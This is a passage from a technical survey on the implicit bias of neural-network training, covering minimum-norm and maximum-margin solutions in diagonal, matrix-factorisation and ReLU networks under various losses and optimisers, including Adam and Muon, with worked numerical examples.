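- In a diagonal network with L layers, it minimises Σᵢ|βᵢ|^(2/L), which for two layers is the sum of absolute values.
- In a convolutional network whose filters are as long as the input, it minimises the same sum for the Fourier coefficients of β.

For the example x = (1, 2) with label +1, both kinds of network can compute any β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1. The fully connected network's minimum is β = (0.2, 0.4), which has the smallest L2 norm. The two-layer diagonal network's minimum is β = (0, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the fully connected network's. The diagonal network thus favours sparse predictors, which ignore some inputs. On the new input (2, −1), the first predictor outputs 0 and the second outputs −0.5.

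The KKT point that uses only the first path gives β = (1, 0), which is sparse but has entries that sum to 1. So if training ends at a KKT point that is not a global minimum, the claim about β can also fail. With three layers, the quantity to minimise is |β₁|^(2/3) + |β₂|^(2/3). This is 1 at (1, 0) and 0.63 at (0, 0.5), but 1.03 halfway between them. Because it rises between the two points, (1, 0) is a local minimum.

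For ReLU networks, small weights limit how sharply the function bends. Consider a two-layer network with a single input number x. Each unit u ReLU(vx + b) has a kink where vx + b = 0, and the slope of the function changes there by |uv|. If the bias b doesn't count towards the norm, a change in slope of size s adds at least s to half the squared norm. Savarese and colleagues (2019) used this relationship to connect the smallest norm that can represent a function to the function's total change in slope, and Ongie and colleagues extended the idea to several inputs. If the bias does count, as it does in the minimum-norm problem for homogeneous networks, the least that a kink at x = p can add is √(1 + p²) times larger, so the same change in slope requires a larger norm when it is farther from zero.

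*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses these costs to find the exact minimum-norm classifiers in one dimension. Take the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The best function passes through all four points with slopes −2, 1 and −2, so its slope changes by 3 twice and its cost is 6 when biases are not counted. When biases are not counted, infinitely many functions can share the minimum cost. When they are counted, only one function has the minimum cost, and it has exactly one kink within each run of equal labels except the first and last. No piecewise-linear function that fits the data with margin one has fewer kinks. These results hold for datasets with at least three label changes, given a mild condition on the signs of the inputs.

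The limit also depends on which layers are trained. Chizat and Bach compared training both layers of a wide ReLU network with training only the output layer. Training both layers favours functions that need only a few units, and in their two-dimensional experiments it produced decision boundaries made of straight pieces. Training only the output layer leads to the largest margin in a different norm, and the boundaries were smooth.

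### Which KKT points training reaches

For general homogeneous networks, recent work still shows only that the limit is a KKT point. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for any training algorithm, provided that the loss tends to zero and the gradients align with the weights. These conditions don't determine whether the KKT point is a minimum-norm solution.

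More precise answers exist for very small networks. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, trained the network

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g

on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear classifier can separate. They proved that if gradient descent with a constant step size keeps |w| above |b|, the direction of (|w|, b, g) converges to that of (2, 0, −1), the global minimum-norm solution. The decision boundaries end up at −½ and ½, halfway between the classes. This covers every start in that region for which the step size is at most |w|/2.

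The other possible outcome is that training never fits the data. If b ≤ −|w|, both ReLUs output zero on all three examples, so w and b never change and the total logistic loss stays above 1.9. This region covers a quarter of the directions in the (w, b) plane. In this network, starts that do reach a perfect fit never end at a worse KKT point, at least while |w| stays above |b|.

The one-dimensional networks of Drabik and colleagues do have KKT points that are not global minima. On the four-point dataset, networks with four hidden units have KKT points with objective values of 7 and 11, compared with the minimum of 6. The functions at these points have extra kinks beyond the outermost label changes. Adding a skip connection, a term cx + d whose weights do not count towards the norm, leaves only KKT points that are global minima. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing a unit changes the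 output only by a linear function, which the skip connection can absorb. Descent therefore has more ways to reduce the norm of the weights.

Drabik and colleagues also trained such networks on random datasets, using Adam and a small explicit penalty on the squared norm, with 60 random seeds in each setting. With a skip connection, the runs that separated the data consistently came close to the lowest possible penalised loss. Without a skip connection, the best runs reached it, but the average and worst runs typically ended well above it. The suboptimal points therefore attract training in practice, at least with a penalty. Drabik and colleagues say it is an open problem which KKT points gradient flow selects without a penalty or a skip connection, and warn that an experiment to find out would be hard because the direction can converge so slowly.

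## The square loss: why the start still matters in deep networks

The results for deep networks under an exponential-type loss depend on the weights growing without bound, so that whatever training leaves unchanged becomes a vanishing share of them. Under the square loss, exact fits have finite weights. The gradient is zero there and the flow stops, so whatever training conserved remains in the final weights. In linear least squares, the conserved part is the component of the starting weights perpendicular to the inputs. In deep networks, the conserved quantities include the differences between the layers' squared norms.

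### Two weights and one example

Let the output be f = uv, with one training example whose input and label are both 1. Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits exactly, and the smallest squared norm on it is 2, at u = v = 1 and u = v = −1. Gradient flow on the loss ½(1 − uv)² obeys

du/dt = (1 − uv)v, dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

so d = u² − v² never changes. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, use this to write the squared norm in terms of d and the output:

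u² + v² = √(d² + 4(uv)²)

From the start (3, 0), d is 9, so the flow ends with a squared norm of √85, or about 9.2. The final weights are about (3.02, 0.33).

Under the exponential loss, the weights follow the same curve but do not stop at uv = 1, so the fixed difference of 9 becomes negligible as they grow. When rescaled to an output of one, the weights have a squared norm of 2.19 at uv = 10 (reached at about t = 1,100) and 2.002 at uv = 100.

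A balanced start avoids the problem under the square loss. The flow from (ε, ε) ends at (1, 1), the minimum-norm solution. Unlike in linear regression, the start cannot be exactly zero, because (0, 0) is a saddle where the gradient vanishes. The flow takes time of about log(1/ε) to leave the saddle's neighbourhood. Min and colleagues also show that the loss falls at the relative rate 2(u² + v²), which is at least 2|d|. An unbalanced start therefore guarantees fast training, although it ends at larger weights.

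### The 2020 conjecture

Poggio and colleagues conjectured that the minimum-norm result fails under the square loss for networks that have more than two layers and cannot be reduced to kernels (linear models on fixed features). They had no proof, and based the conjecture on not finding a mechanism as robust as the one they saw in exponential-type losses.

The conjecture is true if it means that some starts lead to solutions that don't have minimum norm, and the two-weight example shows that two layers are enough for this. With three weights and output uvs, training also conserves u² − v². From (3, 0.1, 0.1), this difference stays at 8.99, so the squared norm ends above 8.99, while the minimum is 3. But if the conjecture means that training never finds the minimum-norm solution, it is false, because the start (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) leads to (1, 1, 1).

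Starting close to zero makes every conserved difference small. Theorists usually fix a vector θ₀, start training from sθ₀ and let s tend to zero, a limit that *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) calls infinitesimal initialisation. The solution reached in this limit no longer depends on the size of the starting vector, but it may still depend on its direction.

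The earlier network with two separate paths is trained on the example x = (1, 2) with label 1. Every weight in the first path starts at s and has later value a, while every weight in the second, better path starts at 0.4s and has later value b. With two layers, b = 0.4a²/s throughout training. As s tends to zero, the first path's contribution to the final output vanishes, and the endpoint of the flow approaches the minimum-norm solution.

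With three layers, 1/b again falls twice as fast as 1/a, so b is only about 2s when a reaches 1. For every small s, the flow ends near the first path alone, with a squared norm of about 3, although 1.89 would be enough. The same happens from nearby starts. In this network at least, the behaviour does change beyond the conjecture's limit of two layers.

It does not mark a difference between the losses, though, since the exponential loss leads to the same suboptimal direction from these starts.

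### How the size of the start changes the fit

The size of the start can also decide which norm training minimises. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, credit Woodworth and colleagues (2020) with working this out for diagonal linear networks. A simple version computes β·x, where each coefficient is βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ² and every pᵢ and qᵢ starts at α. Gradient flow multiplies pᵢ and divides qᵢ by the same factor, so it conserves pᵢqᵢ = α². With one training example x, the coefficients are

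βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ)

where ν is a single number that grows until the output equals the label. The table shows where the flow ends for the example from linear regression, with input (1, 2) and label 5.

| Start α | Final β | Sum of absolute values of β | Squared norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 400 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 5.06 |
| 0.1 | (0.15, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.58 |
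| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.51 |

From a large start, β is the fit with the smallest L2 norm, as in ordinary linear regression. From a small start, it approaches (0, 2.5), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. With any number of examples, the flow ends at the exact fit that minimises Σᵢ φ(βᵢ), where φ′(β) = arcsinh(β/2α²). When α is large, φ′(β) is nearly proportional to β, so φ is close to a multiple of β². When α is tiny, φ′(β) is close to log(1/α²) for every positive β that is not tiny, so φ is close to a multiple of |β|.

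The last column gives the squared norm of the weights, since "norm" in deep networks usually refers to the weights. Producing a coefficient βᵢ takes weights of squared norm at least |βᵢ|, and only the small starts end near the resulting minimum of 2.5. At α = 10 the function the network computes has the smallest L2 norm, but the weights are far from minimum norm because they barely move from their initial squared norm of 400.

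Bartlett and colleagues describe a similar division in wide two-layer networks. If the starting weights are large enough and there are enough units, the network stays in a linear regime, where its linearisation around those weights predicts the final fit. Smaller starting weights, which they consider perhaps more realistic, lead to essentially different behaviour.

How small the start must be depends on the data. In the table, the unwanted coefficient β₁ shrinks roughly in proportion to α. If the input were (1, 1.1), β₁ would shrink only as α^0.18, and halving it would require a start about 45 times smaller. The size of the start also affects how well the network predicts. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) trained diagonal networks with the square-root loss, and smaller starts gave larger improvements in mean squared error as training neared an exact fit.

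### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

For linear networks with several outputs, researchers at first expected training from small initial weights to find the minimum-norm weights. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, wrote an unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ and trained U to match a few linear measurements of it, such as some of its entries. The nuclear norm of X, which is the sum of its singular values, equals the sum of the squared entries of U, so the fit with the smallest nuclear norm also has the smallest weights.

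They conjectured that gradient flow from a vanishing full-rank start finds this fit whenever it converges to an exact fit. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied does not matter. In that case the flow has an exponential formula like the one for diagonal networks. In experiments on 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2, a near-zero start gave a good reconstruction from 300 measurements, although U had 2,500 adjustable entries.

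Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found the first signs that gradient descent does not always minimise the nuclear norm. They reconstructed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from some of their entries. With many entries, gradient descent came close to the smallest nuclear norm. With few, its solution had a larger nuclear norm than the one found by nuclear-norm minimisation, but it had a lower effective rank (a smooth measure of how many singular values matter) and was closer to the original matrix.

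Their analysis of the singular values suggests why. In a product of N matrices, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N). Larger values therefore grow faster than smaller ones, and this effect is stronger in deeper products.

A year before the 2020 conjecture, Arora and colleagues also published a result that bears directly on it. If the measurements commute and the flow starts at a vanishing multiple of the identity matrix, it minimises the nuclear norm at every depth, provided that it converges to an exact fit. But with three layers, the smallest squared norm of the weights that can produce a given matrix is 3Σσ^(2/3), where σ ranges over the matrix's singular values, and this is not a multiple of the nuclear norm.

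They constructed data for which the two goals conflict. The flow ends at a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0, and a three-layer network needs a total squared norm of 6 to represent it. Adding 0.5 to two off-diagonal entries keeps the fit exact and changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the required squared norm to 5.82. So a three-layer linear network can miss the minimum-norm weights even from a vanishing, perfectly balanced start. However, the identity start is special because it keeps every matrix diagonal in examples like this.

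In some problems the weights grow without bound. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, consider a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1, whose bottom-right entry is 0, and whose top-left entry x is learned in training. Its nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0.

Every exact fit has determinant −1. But a singular value that changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, as it is with probability one half for a symmetric random start, the flow can only approach an exact fit as x goes to infinity. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, x must exceed about 100. Every norm of the matrix grows without limit while the matrix gets closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen suggest that training lowers the rank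 rather than any norm.

Their example does not strictly refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which assumes that the flow converges to an exact fit. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed a counterexample that does refute it and proposed a replacement. Under some assumptions, as the starting point approaches zero, the flow behaves like a greedy algorithm that first settles on a rank-one matrix, then allows rank two if the fit is still imperfect, and so on.

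The process is easiest to see when the data include the whole matrix. If its eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the flow starts from 10⁻⁶ times the identity, the eigenvalue 4 appears in the learned matrix at about t = 1.7 and the eigenvalue 1 at about t = 6.9. Between those times, the learned matrix has almost exactly rank one. With incomplete data, the flow stops at the first rank that allows an exact fit, even if a higher-rank fit would have smaller weights.

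### One ReLU neuron

The exact result for linear regression fails even for a single ReLU. Vardi and Shamir trained the model ReLU(w·x) from w = 0 on the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit the data exactly whenever s ≤ 0, and the minimum-norm solution has s = 0.

Early in training w₂ is positive, so for γ > 0 the network's output on the third example is positive, and the error on that example pushes w₃ below zero. Later w₂ turns negative and the ReLU switches off on that example, so nothing moves w₃ back. Vardi and Shamir proved that the flow ends with s at about −0.04 for γ = 1 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

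They concluded that no norm or other function of the weights alone can describe what training selects. Suppose that training always picks the exact fit with the smallest value of some function R(w), where R does not depend on the data. The different values of γ allow the same fits with s ≤ 0 but lead training to different ones, so R must be equal at all those endpoints. Rotating and rescaling the data extends this equality to every non-zero w, so R is constant and cannot distinguish one fit from another.

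In the example, the norm of w at s = −0.21 is only about 0.1% above the minimum. Vardi and Shamir also proved that, for a single neuron starting at zero, the norm is never more than twice the minimum if training reaches an exact fit. Because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the flow never moves away from any exact fit w*. It starts at a distance of ‖w*‖ from w* and ends no farther away, so the norm of the endpoint is at most 2‖w*‖.

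For a network with one hidden ReLU and a trained output weight, they reach a similar impossibility result. A function of the weights can express only a preference for balance between the two layers. The result depends on an assumption about the limiting endpoint. They support this assumption with simulations from starts as small as 10⁻⁵ but do not prove it.

Lai and colleagues measured the distance between the endpoint of training and the minimum-norm solution on typical data instead of worst-case data. They trained one or two ReLU neurons with fixed output signs on random inputs in very high dimension. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, this distance is of order √(n/d) for n examples.

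### Wide linear networks and orthogonal inputs

Several positive results assume well-arranged initial weights instead of vanishingly small ones, or restrict the data. Min and colleagues studied linear networks with one hidden layer of h units. As in linear regression, the part of the first layer perpendicular to the training inputs never changes. The final linear map is the minimum-norm least-squares solution plus an error equal to that unchanged part multiplied by the final output weights.

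The error is zero if the unchanged part starts perpendicular, across the hidden units, to the rest of the network's weights. Independent random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so a wide network nearly meets this condition by chance. If the starting weights have standard deviation 1/√h, the bound on the error shrinks like 1/√h. But the squared norm of all the starting weights then stays at about the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, however wide the network is. This result is again about the function the network learns, and the weights themselves can stay far from their minimum norm.

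*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that gradient flow converges to the minimum-norm *weights* in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The proof assumes that the training inputs are orthogonal and that the starting weights are balanced, with a scale that tends to zero. At first the hidden units' weights change direction but stay tiny. One group of units then grows until it fits all the positive labels, and another group later fits all the negative ones.

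Sharing units in this way reduces the norm of the weights. If n perpendicular inputs of length one all have label 1, a single unit can fit them with half the squared norm equal to √n, whereas using a separate unit for each input would require n.

The theorem requires at least one unit with a positive output weight that is initially active on every positively labelled example, and a matching unit for the negative labels. A random unit is active on 50 given perpendicular inputs with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so a network would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ units to be likely to contain one by chance.

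Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic widths in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. They cite a 2025 result by Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues that a network narrower than about 2ⁿ units almost certainly misses the minimum-norm solution, even as the starting weights tend to zero. But far fewer units are enough to fit the data. Town and colleagues' bound implies that 40 units fit 1,000 perpendicular inputs with a probability of about 99%, provided neither positive nor negative labels are rare.

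They also proved that the resulting weights are not much too large. In the limit of a vanishing start, the network waits at one saddle after another. At each jump a single unit grows and fits all the remaining examples on which it is active and whose label has its sign, which is about half of the remaining examples with that sign. If every label is 1 and each unit fits exactly half of what is left, half the squared norm comes to

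√(n/2) + √(n/4) + √(n/8) + …

or about 2.4√n, compared with the minimum of √n. The theorem guarantees a factor of at most 5 with high probability when all labels have the same size. When Town and colleagues trained six units on 64 perpendicular inputs, the loss fell in sudden drops at the times they had predicted without training the network.

For this kind of data, a small start gives nearly, but not exactly, the smallest weights. The bound does not show how the excess shrinks as the network widens. The analysis also covers only two-layer networks, so it does not apply to those in the 2020 conjecture.

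### Adding weight decay

Poggio's group later returned to the square loss in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* (2023), which combines the equations for norm and direction with normalisation and weight decay. Separating norm from direction connects the square loss to the margin. If the labels are ±1 and every layer's direction has norm one, an exact fit requires ρmᵢ = 1 for every example, where ρ is the product of the layers' norms and mᵢ is the normalised output times the label. Among exact fits, the one with the smallest ρ therefore has the largest margin.

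Weight decay slowly removes the memory of the start, as it does in linear least squares. In the two-weight example, adding the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) gives

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²)

so the imbalance decays to zero. With λ = 0.001 it halves every 347 units of time. From (3, 0) the weights first reach a nearly exact fit with a squared norm of about 9.2, then slide along the curve of fits until they are balanced, at u² = v² = 1 − λ. The preference for small weights now comes from an explicit penalty, so this no longer explains how training without one could find them.

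The penalty does not correct every bad start. In the three-layer network with two paths, it shrinks the small weights of the better path faster than the remaining error can make them grow. For small λ, training still ends with a solution that uses only the first path and has a squared norm close to 3 instead of 1.89.

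## Finite steps, other optimisers and other architectures

The convergence theorem for homogeneous networks describes gradient flow on the full training set, with no penalty on the weights. Real training takes finite steps on random batches, usually with a more elaborate optimiser than gradient descent and some weight decay, and few current networks are homogeneous. Researchers have relaxed most of the theorem's assumptions separately. Convergence to a KKT point usually still holds, but often for a different norm or only under further conditions.

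### Large steps

If a quadratic loss has curvature s in some direction, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηs. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if s is below 2/η. For a general loss, the quantity corresponding to s is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, known as the sharpness. Standard proofs that every step lowers the loss require the sharpness to stay below 2/η.

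Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that neural networks often train right at this limit, where the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. They called this the edge of stability. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Wu, Braverman and Lee, 2023) shows it in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. With step size 0.01, the loss fell steadily and the sharpness stayed below 2/η = 200. With step size 0.1, the loss oscillated, the sharpness sometimes exceeded 2/η = 20, and the test accuracy was higher.

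Gradient flow is a poor model of such a run, because the loss never rises under gradient flow. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a better model, the central flow, which follows the gradient but stays in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. In earlier experiments, the central flow closely matched the average path of gradient descent across many datasets and architectures. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillations, and so also reproduces the sharpness overshooting 2/η before it settles. These models describe the path of training, but they have not yet led to a theorem about the margin.

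For linear classifiers, large steps do not change the limit. Wu and colleagues proved that for the logistic loss, separable data and any constant step size, the loss eventually falls like 1/t and the direction of the weights still approaches the maximum-margin direction like 1/log t. They assume that the support vectors span the same space as all the inputs and have strictly positive coefficients in ŵ.

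A dataset of two examples shows why the oscillations caused by a large step size stay bounded under the logistic loss. The inputs are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), both with label +1, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Gradient descent starts at (0, 1) with step size 8. The examples pull w₂ in opposite directions, and it jumps from 1 to −2.7 and then to 4.3, while the total loss rises from 1.6 to 4.2. However, each example's weight in the gradient never exceeds one, which keeps w₂ between −8 and 8. w₁ never falls, and it grows by at least 0.4 at every step that starts with a misclassified example. After at most 200 such steps, 0.1w₁ exceeds 8 and both examples stay correctly classified.

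The exponential loss has no such limit on its gradient. From the same start, the first step takes w₂ to −17.8, the second takes it to about 3 × 10⁸, and the weights then diverge. Wu and colleagues prove that such divergence can happen on separable data, so the two losses behave alike only when the steps are small.

Cai and colleagues extend the KKT theorem for deep networks to any constant step size η, provided the outputs have continuous second derivatives and the loss has already fallen below a threshold proportional to 1/η. Under an exponential-type loss, the curvature shrinks along with the loss, so training eventually leaves the edge of stability and gradient flow becomes a good model of it again. Large steps can still affect which KKT point training approaches.

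Under the square loss the curvature does not vanish, so the step size η limits where training can end. In the two-weight example, with output uv and label 1, the sharpness at an exact fit is u² + v², so gradient descent is unstable at any fit whose squared norm exceeds 2/η. Starting from (3, 0), gradient flow ends at a squared norm of 9.2. With η = 0.25 the limit is 8, and gradient descent from the same point oscillates for a few steps before settling at about 5.7. Each step multiplies u² − v², which gradient flow would conserve, by 1 − η²(1 − uv)², so large errors make the weights more balanced. Large steps therefore bring training closer to the minimum-norm solution than gradient flow does in this example. Wu and colleagues mention a proof of a similar balancing effect in matrix factorisation.

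### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent adds a random error to every step, but under an exponential-type loss this error fades. Schechtman and Schreuder show how in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*. They follow the direction of the weights and find that it moves with an effective step size proportional to

η ‖w‖^(L−2) Σᵢ |ℓ′(qᵢ)|

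where L is the order of homogeneity and qᵢ is the output on example i times its label. Even if η is constant, this quantity shrinks as the gradient weights do. For a linear classifier, it is roughly 1/(k log k) at step k. Steps of this size add up to infinity, so the direction can still travel as far as it has to. Their squares have a finite sum, so the random errors, which are zero on average, largely cancel.

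The distance between the direction of the parameters and the set of KKT directions therefore tends to zero. This holds for ReLU networks and any constant step size, whatever slope the software uses at a ReLU's kink. The result does not show that the direction converges to a single KKT direction.

The proof assumes that, from some step onwards, the normalised margin stays above a fixed positive number. Under gradient flow, a low enough loss guarantees this because the smoothed margin never falls. With random steps and ReLUs, a single bad step could in principle undo the separation, and Schechtman and Schreuder do not prove that such steps eventually stop.

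### The optimiser chooses the norm

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given L2 length. Steepest descent generalises it to any norm ‖·‖. The dual norm of a vector g is

‖g‖* = max of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ = 1

and steepest descent takes the step u with ‖u‖ ≤ ‖∇ℒ‖* that makes u·∇ℒ as negative as possible. If the norm is the largest absolute coordinate, every weight moves by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient matter, which gives sign gradient descent. If the norm is the sum of absolute values, only the weight with the largest gradient moves, which gives coordinate descent.

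Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved that in a homogeneous network, each of these methods raises the margin measured in its own norm. Their argument is shorter than the one for gradient flow. Let s = ‖∇ℒ‖*. In the limit of small steps, the weights move at speed s in the chosen norm, and the loss falls at rate s². Euler's identity gives, as before,

−w·∇ℒ ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ)

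and by the definition of the dual norm the left side is at most ‖w‖s. Hence

d/dt log log(1/ℒ) = s²/(ℒ log(1/ℒ)) ≥ L s/‖w‖ ≥ L d(log ‖w‖)/dt

The last inequality holds because the norm cannot grow faster than the weights move. The smoothed margin log(1/ℒ)/‖w‖ᴸ therefore never falls once the loss is below one. The proof works only if the same norm measures both the speed and the size of the weights.

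Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that every limiting direction is the direction of a KKT point of the problem of minimising ½‖w‖² in the chosen norm, subject to a margin of at least one. For norms other than L2, they did not show that the direction converges.

The earlier linear classifier example, x = (1, 2) with label +1, shows how much the norm matters. All the solutions below have margin one.

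| Method | Norm | Minimum-norm solution | Output on the new input (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 | (1/5, 2/5) | 0 |
| Sign gradient descent | Largest absolute coordinate | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute values | (0, 1/2) | −1/2 |

With the same model, data and loss, sign gradient descent and coordinate descent give the new input opposite labels, and gradient descent puts it exactly on the decision boundary.

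### A theorem for Adam and Muon

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value, so the ratio is close to plus or minus one and Adam resembles sign gradient descent.

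Muon is a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. In its ideal form, it sets every non-zero singular value of the averaged gradient matrix to one and keeps the singular vectors. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value.

In February 2026 Gronich and Vardi turned these resemblances into a theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. It makes these assumptions:

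- The network is homogeneous of order L and its outputs have continuous gradients, which allows squared ReLUs but not ordinary ones.
- The step size shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1), but the steps still add up to infinity. A step size of 1/t qualifies for every L above one.
- The direction of the weights converges to one that separates the data.
- Adam runs with ε = 0, and v averages over at least as long a period as m. Muon computes its singular values exactly.

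The limit is then the direction of a KKT point for a norm that depends on the optimiser:

| Optimiser | Norm |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | L2 |
| Adam, or sign gradient descent with momentum | Largest absolute weight |
| Muon on every weight matrix | Largest spectral norm of any matrix |
| Muon on the matrices and Adam on the other weights | The larger of the two previous norms, after rescaling by the step sizes |

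Gronich and Vardi tested this with two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. They used a step size proportional to t^(−0.8), set ε to 10⁻²⁰ and trained until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign gradient descent with momentum the largest margins in the maximum-coordinate norm. The ranking was the same for squared ReLUs and for ordinary ReLUs, which the theorem does not cover. The cosine of the angle between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of each run, which supports the assumption that the direction converges.

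### Adam with an ordinary step size

The condition on the step size excludes many common schedules. In a three-layer network the step must shrink faster than t^(−2/3), whereas practitioners often keep it constant or lower it slowly. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, published nine months later, studied Adam with step sizes proportional to t^α, again with ε = 0, and found three cases:

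- If α is below 1/L − 1, Adam favours the maximum-coordinate norm, as in the earlier theorem.
- If α is between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½, it favours the same norm, provided that the direction of the gradient converges and no coordinate of the limit is zero.
- If α is above 1/L − ½, no fixed norm describes the limit. This includes constant steps in any network with L above two.

The change occurs because v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, can shrink no faster than β₂ᵗ over t steps, where β₂ is the fraction of v that Adam keeps at each step. When the steps are large, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than this, so old gradients permanently dominate v. The relative sizes of v's coordinates then settle at values that depend on the whole history of training, including the large early gradients.

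From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed scale for each weight. Its limiting directions are those of KKT points for the weighted norm Σⱼ √ωⱼ wⱼ², where ωⱼ is the frozen value for weight j. However, the ωⱼ differ from run to run. For linear networks with one unit per layer, Gronich and Vardi construct datasets of two examples on which changing only the initial weights moves the limiting direction continuously over a whole region. No non-constant function of the weights can therefore replace the norm in such networks. For wider linear networks, they rule out every non-constant convex function, including every squared norm.

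The frozen average also sets the speed of training. In this regime the loss falls by a factor of e about every 2/log(1/β₂) steps, whatever the schedule, or about every 2,000 steps for the common choice β₂ = 0.999. This exponential decay is far faster than the roughly 1/t decay under gradient descent.

Experiments on three-layer ReLU networks agreed with these predictions. The maximum-coordinate margin was largest for the schedule t^(−0.7) and smallest for the nearly constant schedules. With constant steps, the run that supplied the values ωⱼ had a larger margin, measured in the norm weighted by those values, than four runs from other random starts.

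In practice ε is not zero, and the PyTorch library sets it to 10⁻⁸ by default. Once √v falls far below ε, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and becomes gradient descent with momentum, which should favour the L2 norm. Gronich and Vardi trained networks with this default for up to a million steps. For most of that time the margins were close to those with ε = 0. Late in training, under the faster-decaying schedules, the L2 margin rose and the maximum-coordinate margin fell, but the ranking of the schedules by maximum-coordinate margin did not change. So the limit as time goes to infinity may poorly describe the solution Adam has reached when training stops.

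Muon has a similar problem. It approximates the singular value step by dividing the gradient by its norm plus ε = 10⁻⁷, then applying a polynomial five times. *From Spectral to Frobenius* proves that, for linear classifiers with a suitable constant step size, this version converges to the L2 maximum margin instead of the spectral one. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the procedure only multiplies it by a constant. The usual polynomial has slope 3.4445 at zero, so five rounds multiply small inputs by about 485, and the gradient's norm must be well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the procedure to act this way. Most runs probably stop before the gradient gets that small. Removing ε does not restore the spectral norm, because five rounds leave the singular values unequal, and the limit can then differ from both maximum-margin directions.

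Gronich and Vardi cite work by Baek and colleagues in which Adam tends towards a different solution when it processes the examples in a fixed order than when it uses the full dataset at each step, even for a linear classifier. The result for stochastic gradient descent therefore does not automatically carry over to Adam.

### Biases, skip connections and normalisation

A bias in the last layer is enough to break homogeneity. In the network

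f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

doubling all the weights multiplies the sum by four but c only by two. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also combine terms of different orders. In 2022 the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) still described the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks such as ResNets as "not well-understood".

Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allow different weights to scale at different rates. A network is quasi-homogeneous if there are rates λᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for every c > 0, multiplying each weight wᵢ by c^(λᵢ) multiplies the output by c. In the network above, the last bias has rate 1 and the other weights have rate ½. In a homogeneous network, every rate is 1/L.

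They proved that gradient flow leads to a KKT point for a norm that counts only the weights with the highest rate. A small example shows why. Let

f(x) = p x₁ + u v x₂

where p has rate 1 and u and v have rate ½. To produce a large coefficient q on x₁, the network needs a squared norm of q², but on x₂ it needs only 2q, by setting u = v = √q. As the outputs grow, p becomes far more expensive than u and v, and in the limit only p counts.

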